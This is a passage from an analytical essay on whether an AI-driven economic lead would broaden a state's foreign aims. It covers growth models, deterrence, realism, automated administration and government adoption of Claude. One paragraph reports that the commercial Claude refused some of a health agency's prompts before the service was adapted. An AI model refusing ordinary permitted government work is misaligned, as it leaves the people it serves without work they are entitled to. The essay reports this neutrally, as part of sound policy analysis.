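American companies would also have strong reasons to help technology spread. AI would supply mental labour, but most of the world's factories, raw materials and workers are outside the United States. In Davidson's example, American AI systems teach German workers how to make advanced robots in German factories. Competing AI companies would drive down the price of that advice, so German firms might keep most of the profit. The robots would then build the next generation in Germany. An embargo would cost American companies much of their revenue and might send their customers to Chinese suppliers.

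Davidson therefore concludes that a leader could outgrow the world only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading to rivals. The leader would have to forbid sales that made it richer, accept lower output for a time, and make its own companies comply. He thinks such a policy would conflict with many American values. He can imagine a small group attempting it after a coup, or the United States and its allies extending today's chip export controls to AGI in order to outgrow authoritarian countries.

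This condition matters more for the lag than the formula does. Keeping a technology from half the world is already a very broad foreign aim. The government would have to adopt that aim, and win over companies and allies, before it had the power the policy was meant to bring. The kind of friction that stopped Seward would therefore come at the start. Yet a government might also adopt such a policy in small steps, each justified on security grounds, and the controls on chips show how it could begin.

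Davidson deliberately leaves out military interference. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race between the United States and China as a game, starting with a single round. Cooperation gives the two countries the highest growth, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. If rivals sabotaged each other in practice, a leader would lose part of its gain before it could turn that gain into power.

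### When an early lead lasts

Much of this disagreement is about whether followers close gaps by copying faster than leaders widen them through success. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) built a model of a leader and a follower in which either can happen. The model tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and the hardware available to run it. Some versions also track a gap in ordinary capital.

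Let x be the gap in quality and z the gap in use. Once the initial head start is over, and as long as hardware is plentiful, they change as follows:

dx/dt = λ₁x + βz

dz/dt = ρx + λ₂z

Copying normally makes λ₁ and λ₂ negative, so each gap shrinks on its own. At −0.14, a gap halves in about five years. But wider use produces experience that improves the AI (β), and better AI encourages wider use (ρ). The lead fades if λ₁ + λ₂ is negative and λ₁λ₂ is greater than βρ. Suppose λ₁ and λ₂ are both −0.2, so their product is 0.04. If β and ρ are each 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the follower catches up. If they are each 0.3, their product is 0.09 and the lead grows, even though copying is just as fast.

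A leader can also pull away if it spends its extra income on hardware that the follower can't afford, or if AI improves AI so strongly that λ₁ becomes positive (an intelligence explosion).

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of twenty years each, with head starts of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. He drew most of the other values at random from wide ranges, some based on history. For example, smartphones took about four years to go from 10 to 50 percent adoption, and chip factories take 2.5 to 6.5 years to build. He had no precedent for the strength of β and ρ, so he let them range from zero to one.

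In about a fifth of the runs, the two economies converged. In another 28 percent they were diverging, but after twenty years the leader's income was on average only 30 percent higher. In the remaining half, the leader became at least 100 times richer. If the two economies started equal, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster for two decades to become 100 times richer.

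These shares depend partly on Sytsma's range for λ₁, so they aren't the odds of a real-world outcome. That range, from −0.30 to 0.50, makes AI progress self-reinforcing in about 62 percent of all runs, while 96 percent of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap had self-reinforcing progress. Together, these figures imply that roughly three quarters of the runs with self-reinforcing progress reached the gap, compared with about one in twenty of those without it. The upper end of the range rests partly on an assumption that a quarter of the speed-up in AI software would stay with the leader after copying. If copying were assumed to be more thorough, the same model would produce fewer runaway leads.

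With an intelligence explosion, the hundredfold gap took about ten years on average to open. A state would need a far smaller lead to change its foreign policy, so ten years is not an estimate of the lag. Sytsma treats a fivefold gap as already clearly unequal and tests what a follower could do once the gap reaches that size. A medium-strength effort to restrict the leader's AI progress, hardware and investment prevented the hundredfold gap in only 6 percent of cases with an intelligence explosion, but in 68 percent of cases without one.

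The model favors the leader. It assumes that AGI can replace human workers perfectly and works reliably, and that each economy uses its resources efficiently. It therefore leaves out most of the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, and it also omits alliances and institutional responses. Sytsma also separates the economic capacity to dominate from any political intention to use it, and leaves open whether economic dominance would become political or military dominance.

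Sytsma's earlier study, *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (2025), produced more modest numbers. It simulated two versions of one economy from 2025 to 2045, one in which AI remains a tool that helps people and one in which autonomous agents can replace workers and researchers. The mean and median results from 1,000 runs were as follows.

| Type of AI | Mean growth per year | Median growth per year |
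|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Tools | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Autonomous agents | 5.8% | 4.6% |

By 2045, the economy with agents was on average 3.6 times as large as the one with tools, but a few runs with explosive growth raise that average. At the median growth rates, it would be about 1.7 times as large. In most runs the gap began to widen within 10 to 15 years, and in about 2 percent of runs the economy with agents ended up slightly smaller.

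The study compares kinds of AI, so applying its results to rival countries is an inference. If a leader had agents for twenty years while its rival had only tools, the median growth rates would increase the size of its economy relative to the rival's by about two thirds. Copying would probably reduce that gain. Even the mean growth rate of 5.8 percent is close to the 5 percent that the American economy averaged after 1873, and that growth did not by itself lead the United States to expand its aims quickly.

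### Wealth outside the government's control

A country can grow richer before its government does. The companies that build advanced AI would receive much of the money first, and they would understand the technology better than their regulators do. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that the United States has no predictable balance of power between AI firms and the state, and cites the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in late 2025 and early 2026. Government offices, like firms, would need time to adopt AI.

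Davidson asks whether a company could outgrow the rest of the world. Suppose it had a monopoly on frontier AI and $1 trillion of machines that could copy themselves. It would need to double them every month for nine months to exceed the roughly $400 trillion of physical capital that everyone else owns. He originally bet against machines multiplying that quickly soon after AGI, though he later called it more plausible. He expects that a government would have strong security reasons to intervene. A struggle over who controlled the wealth would follow, and any use of it in foreign policy would have to wait until that was settled.

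### Nuclear weapons and a richer state's freedom

Suppose the conversions went well and one government became several times richer than its nearest rival. It might still be unable to tell the rival what to do if both had nuclear weapons. Goldstein and Salib (2025) explain why in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*. During the Cold War, whichever superpower attacked could expect the other to destroy it in a second strike. That threat depends on how many of the defender's weapons survive an attack, and a much poorer country can afford enough of them.

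If a rival had 300 nuclear warheads, a surprise attack that destroyed 95 percent of them would leave 15, and defences that stopped 80 percent of those would let three through. Most governments would not risk losing three cities for a foreign policy goal. With the same defences, the attack would have to destroy more than 98 percent of the warheads to bring the expected number getting through below one. The attacker would also have to trust a system that nobody had ever tested in war.

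Nikita Lalwani, a former technology director at the White House National Security Council, and Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment, made this case in an interview with 80,000 Hours. In Rodriguez's summary, even a state with a massive lead in AGI "cannot fully impose its will" while its adversary can answer with a devastating nuclear strike. AI might help find targets, but physics and countermeasures would limit that help. Fearon takes the same view in RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025).

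A large enough economic lead might eventually weaken this protection. The June 2026 AI Frontiers article *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* suggests that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and manufacturing military hardware to about a tenth. The leader could then quickly build what it needed to attack a rival's nuclear forces, while the rival, with weaker AI, struggled to build countermeasures in time. Submarines deter because they are hard to find. According to an OpenAI paper on international security, if AI made progress in undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030, navies could by 2040 have detection equipment that would otherwise have been many decades away. The last of twelve planned American submarines would not yet have made its first deployment.

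Both are scenarios, and in both the danger comes years after the lead in AI begins. The leader would have to build and install the sensors and interceptors, then become confident that they worked. Its rival would probably notice, and could add warheads or decoys before the system was ready. The nuclear limit therefore looks fairly strong for the early years of an AI lead and much less certain after that.

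Nuclear deterrence is also a narrow limit. An arsenal protects a state's survival far better than it protects its trade, friends or influence in other regions. A richer state could still lend money, buy allies, build bases and use force against countries without nuclear weapons, as the United States and the Soviet Union did. If it grew peacefully, as Davidson describes, a rival would have no attack to retaliate against. Deterrence would restrain aims that depend on coercing another nuclear power, but many others could expand as soon as the money was available.

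### Signs of fast or slow conversion

CNAS recommends tracking the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier systems. That would help show who leads in AI, but would reveal little about how AI wealth turns into usable power. Sytsma suggests more relevant measures in *Decisive Economic Advantage*: how fast AI use is spreading, how much of their gains countries reinvest in hardware, and how much AI improves through use.

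If AI wealth turns into power quickly, the effects should appear in ordinary industries. The comparison with electricity would look right if most firms used agents and output per worker hardly moved, but wrong if hospitals, builders and freight companies produced much more within two or three years of getting capable agents, without first reorganising around them. Faster growth everywhere would not show whether the leader had gained relative power, so its share of world output is the better measure. That share should stay roughly level if foreign firms reproduce new systems within months, as the slow view expects, and most of the new factories are built abroad. It should rise if copying is slower than that.

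If a state were turning AI wealth into military power, the evidence would be in the price and delivery time of its missiles, ships and sensors, more than in the number of AI contracts its defence ministry signs. Its rivals' nuclear forces may also offer a clue. A rival that suddenly hid more of its weapons, or prepared to launch them at the first warning of an attack, would probably have lost confidence that it could retaliate after being struck first, though it could be mistaken about what the other state's AI could do.

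## The case that greater power need not widen a state's aims

Even if AI gave a government far more money and removed every legislature and budget office that constrained it, its foreign policy might change little. A state's aims are roughly the smaller of what its leaders want and what their government can pay for, carry out and get approved. Loosening those limits therefore widens a state's aims only if its leaders already want more than they can get.

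aims = min(W, C)

In the 1860s American leaders wanted far more than they were able to get. Secretary of State William Seward wanted territory that the Senate wouldn't let him have, so the United States pursued wider aims once its leaders were able to do more. In the Gulf War, leaders wanted less than they were able to get. The coalition could probably have gone on to Baghdad, but President George H. W. Bush chose not to.

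An AI windfall would increase a state's capability, but that would widen its aims only if its leaders already had unfulfilled plans or if the new capability gave them new ones. Sceptics think the breadth of a state's aims depends mostly on other things, especially the dangers it faces and how its economy produces income.

### Danger as the source of ambition

Defensive realism, the theory Zakaria was arguing against, holds that states expand mainly when someone threatens them. States have no world government to protect them, so each must protect itself. But a state that arms or expands to make itself safer frightens its neighbours, who arm in turn or ally against it, and it can end up less safe than before. Scholars call this the security dilemma. Defensive realists conclude that most states do best to keep what they have. Offensive realists reply that no state can be sure how much power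 will keep it safe, so it should take as much as it can.

On the defensive view, a rich and secure state can show restraint without endangering itself. Suppose a country spends 3 percent of its income on forces that protect it adequately. If its economy triples while the threat and the price of forces stay the same, the same protection costs 1 percent of its income. The state in Gilpin's model would spend some of the gain on influence abroad, but a government that wanted only safety would have no reason to.

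Defensive realism predicts restraint after an AI windfall only if the leading state feels safe, and it might not, since its lead could be short and hard to measure. If striking first with AI were likely to bring victory, even a government with no wish to dominate would have a reason to control chips and laboratories abroad before a rival did. The prediction of restraint therefore holds only if attack stays difficult, as nuclear deterrence suggests it would for some years.

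### An argument for staying at home

Erica Lonergan of Columbia University and Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) apply this reasoning to the United States in CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* (2026). A grand strategy is a state's theory of how to make itself secure. They favour one of restraint, with few military commitments, wariness of alliances that could drag the country into war, and a preference for trade and diplomacy over force.

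People who make this case think the United States is already safe. It has nuclear weapons, Russia is in relative decline, and they don't regard China's pursuit of AI dominance as an existential threat. In their view, a gap between the United States and China would matter only if it grew large enough to endanger the United States.

Lonergan and Jensen argue that AI strengthens the case for restraint because its largest effects are on economic power. By their figures, Amazon, Google and Meta together invested $257 billion in 2025, and technology companies spend far more on AI infrastructure than most states spend on security. A government that wanted to benefit would focus on computing power, data, cheap energy and supply chains, at home where possible. Abroad, it would rely less on traditional military alliances and more on looser commercial networks of states, companies and sovereign wealth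 funds. One existing example is Stargate, an AI infrastructure venture whose backers include MGX, an investment firm owned by the Emirati state.

They also expect AI to replace soldiers with machines and some intelligence officers with software. Rising personnel costs have made it harder to modernise American forces, so a smaller military could free money for better equipment. The United States could then cut its defence budget without losing combat power.

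But a government doesn't have to give those savings back to taxpayers. Suppose AI halves the price of a unit of military force, and each 1 percent fall in price leads the government to buy about 0.6 percent more. It would have 52 percent more force while spending 24 percent less. These numbers are invented, but they show how a falling defence budget could look like restraint while the state's reach was growing.

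Machines have replaced soldiers before. *Rise and Fall of Armies* traces the share of the population employed in the military over a thousand years. That share rose as countries grew richer, peaked in the early twentieth century and has fallen since. The United States acquired allies and bases around the world during that decline, so a state can widen its aims while a smaller share of its people serves in the armed forces.

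Lonergan and Jensen recommend restraint but don't predict that Washington will choose it. They write that "overseas raids and threats of land grabs" marked the first year of President Trump's second term, and that military operations seemed to be increasing even as the administration talked about reducing the burden of its alliances. They think the administration's domestic policy fits their advice better, praising its deregulation of AI and its idea of using private equity to build data centres on Army bases.

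This conduct is hard for defensive realists to explain, since by their own account the United States was secure at the time. But it is poor evidence that power from AI widened American aims, because the country's relative power did not jump when its president changed in January 2025. Leaders' own beliefs can apparently raise W without a new threat or a windfall, which supports Beisner's complaint that Zakaria neglected ideas.

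If Davidson is right that a leader has to keep its technology from rivals, this kind of restraint might also prevent the windfall that would test it. Lonergan and Jensen recommend relying less on punitive trade measures, partly to protect American access to foreign suppliers. A government that took their advice might grow very rich without pulling far ahead of its rivals.

### Threats and economic interests as triggers

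In *Who wants to be a major power?*, Fordham (2011) tested three explanations for why some states look beyond their immediate security and adopt what he calls a major-power foreign policy: potential power alone, potential power combined with a growing foreign threat, and potential power combined with growing economic interests abroad. Judging by the military capabilities that states built and how active their diplomacy was, potential power alone was not a sufficient explanation. Threats and economic interests both acted as triggers, though they seemed to push states towards different types of mobilisation.

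Among quantitative studies of ambition, Fordham's gives the most direct support to the claim that a windfall need not widen a state's aims. But it also creates a problem for the argument that economic priorities favour restraint. Fordham finds that economic interests abroad lead states to seek a larger role, and a state that reorganised its foreign policy around commercial networks would acquire more of those interests. Lonergan and Jensen partly anticipate this problem. They expect companies to press Washington for access to foreign markets, data and minerals, and they accept that a strategy built on those interests would probably differ from restraint as its supporters first imagined it.

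Fordham's result is consistent with Zakaria's argument. Potential power is close to what Zakaria calls national power, and he too thinks national power is not enough to widen a state's aims. A rich state might keep its aims small because it has no reason to expand, or because its government can't draw on the country's wealth. Threats may even work partly by making that wealth easier to draw on, since a frightened legislature is more willing to pay for an army. Separating the two explanations would require measuring state power as well as threats and interests.

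Growth can also bring new threats. Ratner (2011) argued that China's foreign policy would expand beyond its traditional security concerns whatever its leaders intended. He thought the Communist Party's policies of putting growth first and not interfering in other countries' affairs were creating new dangers from international terrorism, failing states overseas and openly anti-Chinese regimes. If he was right, a state can follow the defensive realist's rule of expanding only when threatened and still expand as it grows. A state that leads in AI and has data centres and mines in unstable countries could be in the same position.

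### What a country makes and what it takes

A state's economy may also affect what it wants. Markowitz, Fariss and McMahon (2019), in *Producing Goods and Projecting Power*, asked whether states that depend on production seek territory less than states that depend on land rents, meaning income from owning land and what it yields, such as farm rents and oil revenue. A state that depends on land rents gets richer by taking more land, while a manufacturing state needs customers and suppliers, many of them far away, and would gain little from annexing a neighbour's fields.

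The researchers tested two predictions about states that came to depend less on territory for their wealth. These states should have fought over territory less often, and they should have invested more in the ability to project power and then used it at greater distances. The evidence supported both predictions, and the results held after the researchers accounted for regime type, economic development, threats and geography.

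PoliSciData's *Why Land-Oriented Economies Still Fight for Territory* summarises a related 2020 study, in which Markowitz, Mulesky, Graham and Fariss measured states' dependence on land rents over 200 years. Dependence on land predicted military competition over territory across 160 statistical models of various kinds, in both democracies and autocracies. The models all draw on the same history, so their agreement is weaker evidence than 160 independent tests would be. A country might also have turned to manufacturing because it had given up on conquest, in which case its economy would be a result of its modest aims as well as a cause.

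These findings show a change in the type of ambition more than a reduction in its size. The title of the 2020 study, *Productive Pacifists*, describes a producer's attitude to its neighbour's land much better than its behaviour overseas. A state that shifts from farming to industry might become less of a threat to a small country next door but more likely to send warships to a distant country on an important trade route.

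Coe and Markowitz (2021), in *Crude Calculations*, explain why rich countries may find conquest unprofitable even when they are strong enough for it. Higher productivity has two opposite effects. It reduces the people and equipment that a conquest requires, but it also raises the value of what they could have produced at home. A simple formula captures this:

cost of conquest = cN/m

Here N is the military effort needed, m is the effort each unit of resources provides, and c is what that unit would have produced in the civilian economy. This example uses invented numbers, with N at 100 and a prize worth 120.

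| Situation | c | m | Cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before innovation | 1 | 1 | 100 | 20 |
| Civilian productivity grows faster | 4 | 2 | 200 | −80 |
| Military productivity grows faster | 4 | 10 | 40 | 80 |

Investment in innovation has gone mostly to civilian uses since at least 1950, so conquest should have become less profitable over time. To check this, Coe and Markowitz used the costs of comparable wars to estimate what the United States and Iraq, two countries with very different productivity, could gain by conquering the oil and gas reserves of the Persian Gulf. Both effects of productivity appeared, but the higher value of civilian work outweighed the other effect by enough to make conquest generally unprofitable for today's most productive states.

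An AI windfall could raise or lower the cost of conquest in lost civilian output. Most of the money going into AI is commercial, which favours civilian productivity and would tend to raise that cost. But a system that can run a factory can probably also help design and build drones. If military hardware came to need a tenth of the resources, as the AI Frontiers scenario might imply, and civilian productivity rose less than tenfold in the same years, the hardware for a conquest would cost less in lost civilian output than it does now. Holding the territory afterwards is a separate expense, because an occupation needs many people unless machines can do their work too.

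### Chips, minerals and places to put them

Applying this research to AI is an inference, and there is a reasonable inference in each direction.

An AI economy depends heavily on knowledge, and an army can't seize much of it by taking territory. An invader that captured an advanced chip factory would still need its engineers, along with machines, spare parts and materials from several other countries. Software is easier to copy or steal than to capture by invasion. In Markowitz and colleagues' terms, a state that earned its income this way would be a producer. It should care little about territory and a great deal about access to distant suppliers and customers.

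Yet AI also depends on particular places. Lonergan and Jensen point out that companies in Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Germany and Japan have expertise in advanced chips that the United States can't easily bring home. China controls 98 percent of the world's gallium supply and processes 90 percent of rare earth minerals. It recently imposed export controls on critical minerals during a trade dispute, then withdrew them. Data centres also need land and a lot of electricity, which gives governments an interest in places where both are cheap.

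A country can need imported gallium for its chips and still earn nearly all its income from production rather than from mineral rents, so the research on land rents doesn't imply that it will want to own the mine. Buying the gallium is normally easier. But if the supplier may refuse to sell, a government might want bases nearby, a friendly regime in the mining country, or in the extreme case the territory itself. Lonergan and Jensen would respond to this risk with better economic and diplomatic relations, which is also a wider aim, but a much less dangerous one.

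Very advanced AI could also make land more important. At the pace of MacAskill and Moorhouse's illustration, there would be 16 times as many robot-run factories after ten years, and they would need 16 times as much metal, power and space unless they became more efficient. Once machines could copy both workers and factories, the things they couldn't copy would become scarce, and the owners of ore, energy and good sites might collect a growing share of income. A country that began as a producer could then come to depend on land rents again. None of the studies above covers an economy like that.

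Domestic politics could still discourage a government from claiming the land. *Resources and Territorial Claims* (2024) finds that South American states between 1830 and 2001 were less likely to claim territory containing oil or minerals than territory without them. When only some groups stand to profit, others object, and the public suspects the leader's motives. Bolivia's leaders found it easier to rally the country around the lost province of Litoral than around the Chaco, which was potentially rich in oil. A campaign for gallium that mainly benefited a few AI companies might meet similar suspicion. But the argument applies only where an opposition can punish the leader, so it gives no reason to expect restraint from a personal dictatorship.

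### When a new aim looks cheap

Even if threats and interests shape ambition, leaders may want more as they become able to do more. Few governments plan for goals they consider impossible. By Gilpin's law of demand, cheaper influence would raise W along with C. A president who showed no interest in policing a distant sea lane with manned ships might reconsider if drones could do it for a hundredth of the price. The lower loss of life from using force would have a similar effect. We could then infer little about a state's ambition after an AI windfall from its lack of ambition before one.

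This is a good reply to the claim that a secure state would stop, but it is less convincing as a claim about every kind of aim. Fordham found that potential power alone didn't sufficiently explain a major-power foreign policy, which would be surprising if states took up aims just because they had become easier to achieve. The Persian Gulf estimates also show that an aim can be well within a state's reach and still not be worth pursuing. AI might make weapons cheaper without reducing the other burdens of ruling foreigners, such as occupation, lost trade and alliances that form against the conqueror.

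The reply is stronger for aims short of conquest. Subsidising a friendly government, breaking into a rival's networks or patrolling someone else's coast already costs relatively little, and AI could make it cheaper. Because each decision could look minor, a government might acquire much broader aims without ever deciding to become more ambitious. Defensive realists would see little that looked like conquest until other states began to combine against the state.

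### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Capability, threats and economic interests usually rise together, which is why past cases are so hard to read. The useful cases are those in which one changes and the others don't. The three explanations would then predict different changes in a state's aims:

| What changes | If capability drives aims | If threats drive aims | If economic interests drive aims |
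|---|---|---|---|
| The state's AI power jumps while rivals weaken and its supplies stay secure | Wider | Same or narrower | Same |
| A rival becomes more dangerous while the state's own power stays level | Same | Wider | Same |
| A neutral country stops selling a vital mineral | Same | Same | Wider |
| Domestic production replaces the mineral | Same | Same | Narrower |

Domestic production of chips and minerals may offer the best chance of a test, because governments are already trying to increase it. If the United States no longer needed a foreign supplier but kept or enlarged its commitments in that supplier's region, economic need could not have been the main reason for them. One case wouldn't settle the matter, since commitments often outlast their original purpose.

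Comparing several states that face the same change would help more. Markowitz has done this for the Arctic, in a talk that the University of Notre Dame's *Arctic Shock* (2020) advertised as using climate change to test a theory of resource competition. Melting ice gives several countries access to resources at about the same time, so researchers can test whether countries with different economies respond differently. A sudden fall in the price of military drones could allow a similar test for AI, if many countries could buy them. If secure and threatened buyers expanded their aims equally, the cheaper drones would be the likelier cause. If only threatened buyers did so, the result would support defensive realism.

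Government records could help show when a particular ambition began. If officials drew up a plan years before the windfall and a legislature or finance ministry blocked it, as with Seward's plans for the Caribbean, that would be evidence of friction. If nobody proposed the plan until a new weapon had worked in a test, the capability probably inspired it. Such records usually stay secret for decades, so outside observers would at first have to rely on budgets, public strategies and military deployments.

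## Whether automated government would give leaders quicker use of national wealth

If a country is growing rich from AI and its leaders already want more abroad than they can get, how soon they get it depends partly on access, the government's ability to use that wealth. The United States took about twenty years to build that ability. A government that used AI systems as officials might build it faster.

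Access requires both state capacity and authority. State capacity is a government's ability to raise resources, administer and carry out its decisions. Authority is the legal power to decide what it does with those resources. A simple product shows how they combine:

means available abroad = Y × t × c × s × e

Y is national income, t is the share of it owed in tax, c is the share of that tax the government collects, s is the share of revenue spent on foreign policy, and e is what each unit of that spending achieves. Capacity determines c and e. Where the legislature is strong, its votes determine t and s. The table uses invented numbers, starting with an income of 100, a tax rate of 20 percent, a collection rate of 85 percent, a foreign policy share of 10 percent, and an e of 1.

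| Change | Means available abroad |
|---|---|
| None | 1.7 |
| The government collects 95 percent of the tax due | 1.9 |
| AI doubles what each unit of spending achieves | 3.4 |
| Both | 3.8 |
| Both, but the legislature halves the foreign share | 1.9 |

Better tax collection adds little, because a government can't lawfully collect more than it is owed. Even perfect collection would raise the total by only 18 percent. Doubling what each unit of spending achieves helps much more, but the legislature can cancel that gain by halving the foreign share. If it refuses the money altogether, leaders have nothing to spend abroad, however good the government's software is.

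### What software could take over

Tax offices match returns against bank and property records, choose whom to audit and write to people who owe money. AI could do most of this and could look for hidden income that staff never have time to find, but it could not raise the tax rate. An AI boom might also make collection harder. Wages are easy to tax because employers withhold the tax, but large companies can move profits between countries. If AI shifted income from workers to a few such companies, c could fall even as the tax office improved.

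Administration looks like the easiest function to automate, since officials spend much of their time reading, drafting, checking and scheduling. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, consider it plausible, depending on circumstances, that fragile states in long wars could use AI in place of people for intelligence, coordination and decisions. Like Washington in the 1870s, such a state is short of competent officials. A modern great power has plenty and would gain less from the same software. It would also still need people with legal standing to sign contracts, grant permits and answer for mistakes.

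AI can help a government gather information by translating intercepted messages, searching satellite photographs and combining scattered records about individuals. It is less helpful for working out intentions that a foreign leader has told nobody. Pozniak and Sania (2026) point out in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* that governments keep some of their preferences private and deliberately mislead one another, so evaluators often have no agreed right answer to test a system against. An AI analyst could be fast and persuasive but still wrong about what a foreign leader intends.

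Software alone helps least with commanding military force, because someone still has to build the ships and drones. AI can plan a campaign, steer drones and schedule repairs, but the systems have to work reliably. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that frontier AI was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. He considered partially autonomous weapons, like those Ukraine uses, vital.

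### Clerks or senators

For most of what Seward wanted before 1889, authority seems to have been scarcer than capacity, since more clerks would not have changed any senator's mind. Polk's record suggests the same. Capacity mattered more for the later expansion overseas, but Congress had to fund the fleet and pass the civil service reforms, so the lack of capacity was partly due to a lack of authority.

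If Seward's State Department had had a full staff of AI officials in 1868, it would have sent better dispatches and drafted treaties faster, but the Senate would still have had to approve each treaty by a two-thirds vote. Pozniak and Sania make the same point about modern diplomacy, which domestic ratification and bureaucratic procedure still constrain. Some of the delay that a historian might attribute to slow state-building therefore came from the need for authorisation, and AI officials would not remove it.

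Automation could still weaken a legislature's control indirectly. Executives can usually move some money between budget lines and use emergency powers within limits. An executive with tireless AI lawyers and accountants might find many more lawful transfers than human staff would, and could complete them before the legislature noticed. Legislators could spot the transfers with similar systems if they bought them and hired people to run them. If this inference about the technology is right, the balance between the branches would depend on which adopted AI first.

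### AI inside the American government

Good evidence about government use of advanced AI is scarce, but a lawsuit has produced an unusually detailed account of one case. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives a largely undisputed history of how the federal government came to use Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

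| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Intelligence and defence agencies begin using Claude |
| March 2025 | The defence department begins using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work |
| June 2025 | The government clears Claude for its most sensitive unclassified cloud work |
| July 2025 | The defence department signs a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million |
| August 2025 | Anthropic and the General Services Administration announce a deal to supply all three branches of government |

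Claude went from first use to an offer covering the whole federal government in under two years, roughly a tenth of the time that the navy and civil service reforms took. Much of the speed still depended on the state's own procedures. An AI official may arrive already trained, but the government still has to decide whether to trust it. Anthropic waited 18 months for the clearance that let it support top-secret projects. The next supplier would face a similar wait, although a company that already had clearance could presumably bring in new models faster.

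An agreement worth at most $100 million a year is only about a hundredth of one percent of what the defence department spends, though contractors also build Claude into products they sell to the government. In his February statement, Amodei described extensive use of Claude for intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations. He was defending his company in a dispute at the time, and he gave no figures for hours saved or posts replaced. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth also praised Claude, telling Anthropic in February 2026 that it had "exquisite capabilities".

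In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the standard commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to adapt the service. A department that relies on a company's model also relies on that company's judgement about what the model should refuse, though nothing suggests malice or lasting harm in this case.

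None of this shows whether AI has shortened the time between a decision and its execution. Looking for public research that could, Pozniak and Sania screened 79,954 records of papers published between 2018 and April 2026, mostly by title and abstract, and found only 12 that directly evaluated AI for foreign policy. Governments don't want to reveal where they use these systems, and suppliers have commercial reasons not to disclose failures. Pozniak and Sania add that a government can't sensibly test unfinished software during a crisis or a delicate negotiation. If they are right, foreign ministries may adopt AI more slowly than tax offices, where mistakes are easier to find and reverse.

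### Facial recognition and unrest in China

Earlier evidence from China also measures what a government achieved with AI, not just what it bought. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined news reports of 9,267 episodes of political unrest between 2014 and 2020 with records of almost three million government contracts. Police forces and other public security bodies signed 28,023 of those contracts with firms that make facial-recognition AI.

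Prefectures, the level of government below provinces, bought more of the technology after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation), its security agencies' purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the following quarter. But a booming city might have both more protest and more money for technology, so the researchers also isolated the part of unrest that came from the weather. On days when people were protesting somewhere in China, conditions such as thunder and rain affected whether a particular place had unrest too. Using only this variation, the researchers estimated a larger effect, of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

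They then tested whether the purchases reduced unrest. Weather that usually led to unrest had about a quarter less effect in places whose security agencies had accumulated one standard deviation more facial-recognition AI, and about half the effect where the agencies had also bought more high-resolution cameras. Cameras alone did not reduce unrest. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no clear difference, which counts against the possibility that well-run places simply had both more technology and less protest.

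The direction of the result is more certain than its size. With all the controls included, the standard errors are consistent with anything from almost no reduction to slightly more than half. Beraja and colleagues also warn against concluding that China owes its political stability mainly to AI.

Police departments that bought the technology hired fewer people a year later, and more of their recruits went to desk jobs instead of patrols. AI therefore replaced some state employees while creating work for others who could use its output. The agencies also moved quickly, typically within a quarter. But they were spending through established channels on something their superiors already wanted, so their speed is best treated as an estimate of how long it takes to access public money when no one disputes the authority to spend it.

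Facial recognition helped Chinese officials watch and deter their own citizens, but the study didn't examine whether China pursued larger ambitions abroad as a result, so applying the finding to foreign policy requires a further inference. A government that spends less on keeping order might have more left for other purposes, but it might also spend the savings on more surveillance. Facial recognition is also much narrower than the systems that could now draft a budget or plan a supply route.

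### Skipping the usual procedure

Leaders might also get quicker use of national wealth simply because they believed AI left them no time to wait. RAND has explored such decisions in its Day After AGI exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of the Two Moonshots scenario. Participants first learned that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then claimed to have reached AGI itself and asked the US government for direct support. A simulated national security adviser guided the discussion, and the participants had to recommend a response to the president.

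Participants who expected the first country with AGI to gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which the government could carry out only by "short-circuiting" its traditional processes. Those more worried about the technology's dangers were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. Across the runs, participants often proposed investing capital and relaxing energy rules to help AI companies, and some saw a case for giving laboratories access to sensitive or classified data.

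RAND recruits people close to government for its *Infinite Potential* series. In another report from the series, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) report that 119 senior government officials, analysts and subject experts took part in ten runs of a scenario about an AI-generated virus. If the groups in Two Moonshots were similar, the exercise shows which options occur to people of that background and what reasons they give, but not how often a real government would take those options. Its designers set a 12-month deadline, and nobody had to win a vote in Congress or face voters afterwards. Girven, one of the RAND researchers, describes the goal of the series as preparedness rather than prediction.

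Even so, the link between expecting a first-mover advantage and wanting to bypass procedure matters for the lag. It involves authority, which automated administration would leave largely unchanged. It could also take effect before AI had produced any windfall, and even if the advantage were not real. The participants struggled to judge whether the company had built what it claimed, and they wanted the government to be able to check such claims quickly. Without that ability, officials might suspend normal spending controls because of a company's press release.

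### Companies as a check on the state

Private ownership of the leading AI models is a new kind of friction for governments, because a company can attach terms of use to its model, train it to refuse certain tasks and decide whether to supply the next version. A shipyard that sold the American navy a cruiser in the 1890s, by contrast, had no say over where it sailed. A dispute between Anthropic and the US defence department (which the administration calls the Department of War) has tested how strong this friction is.

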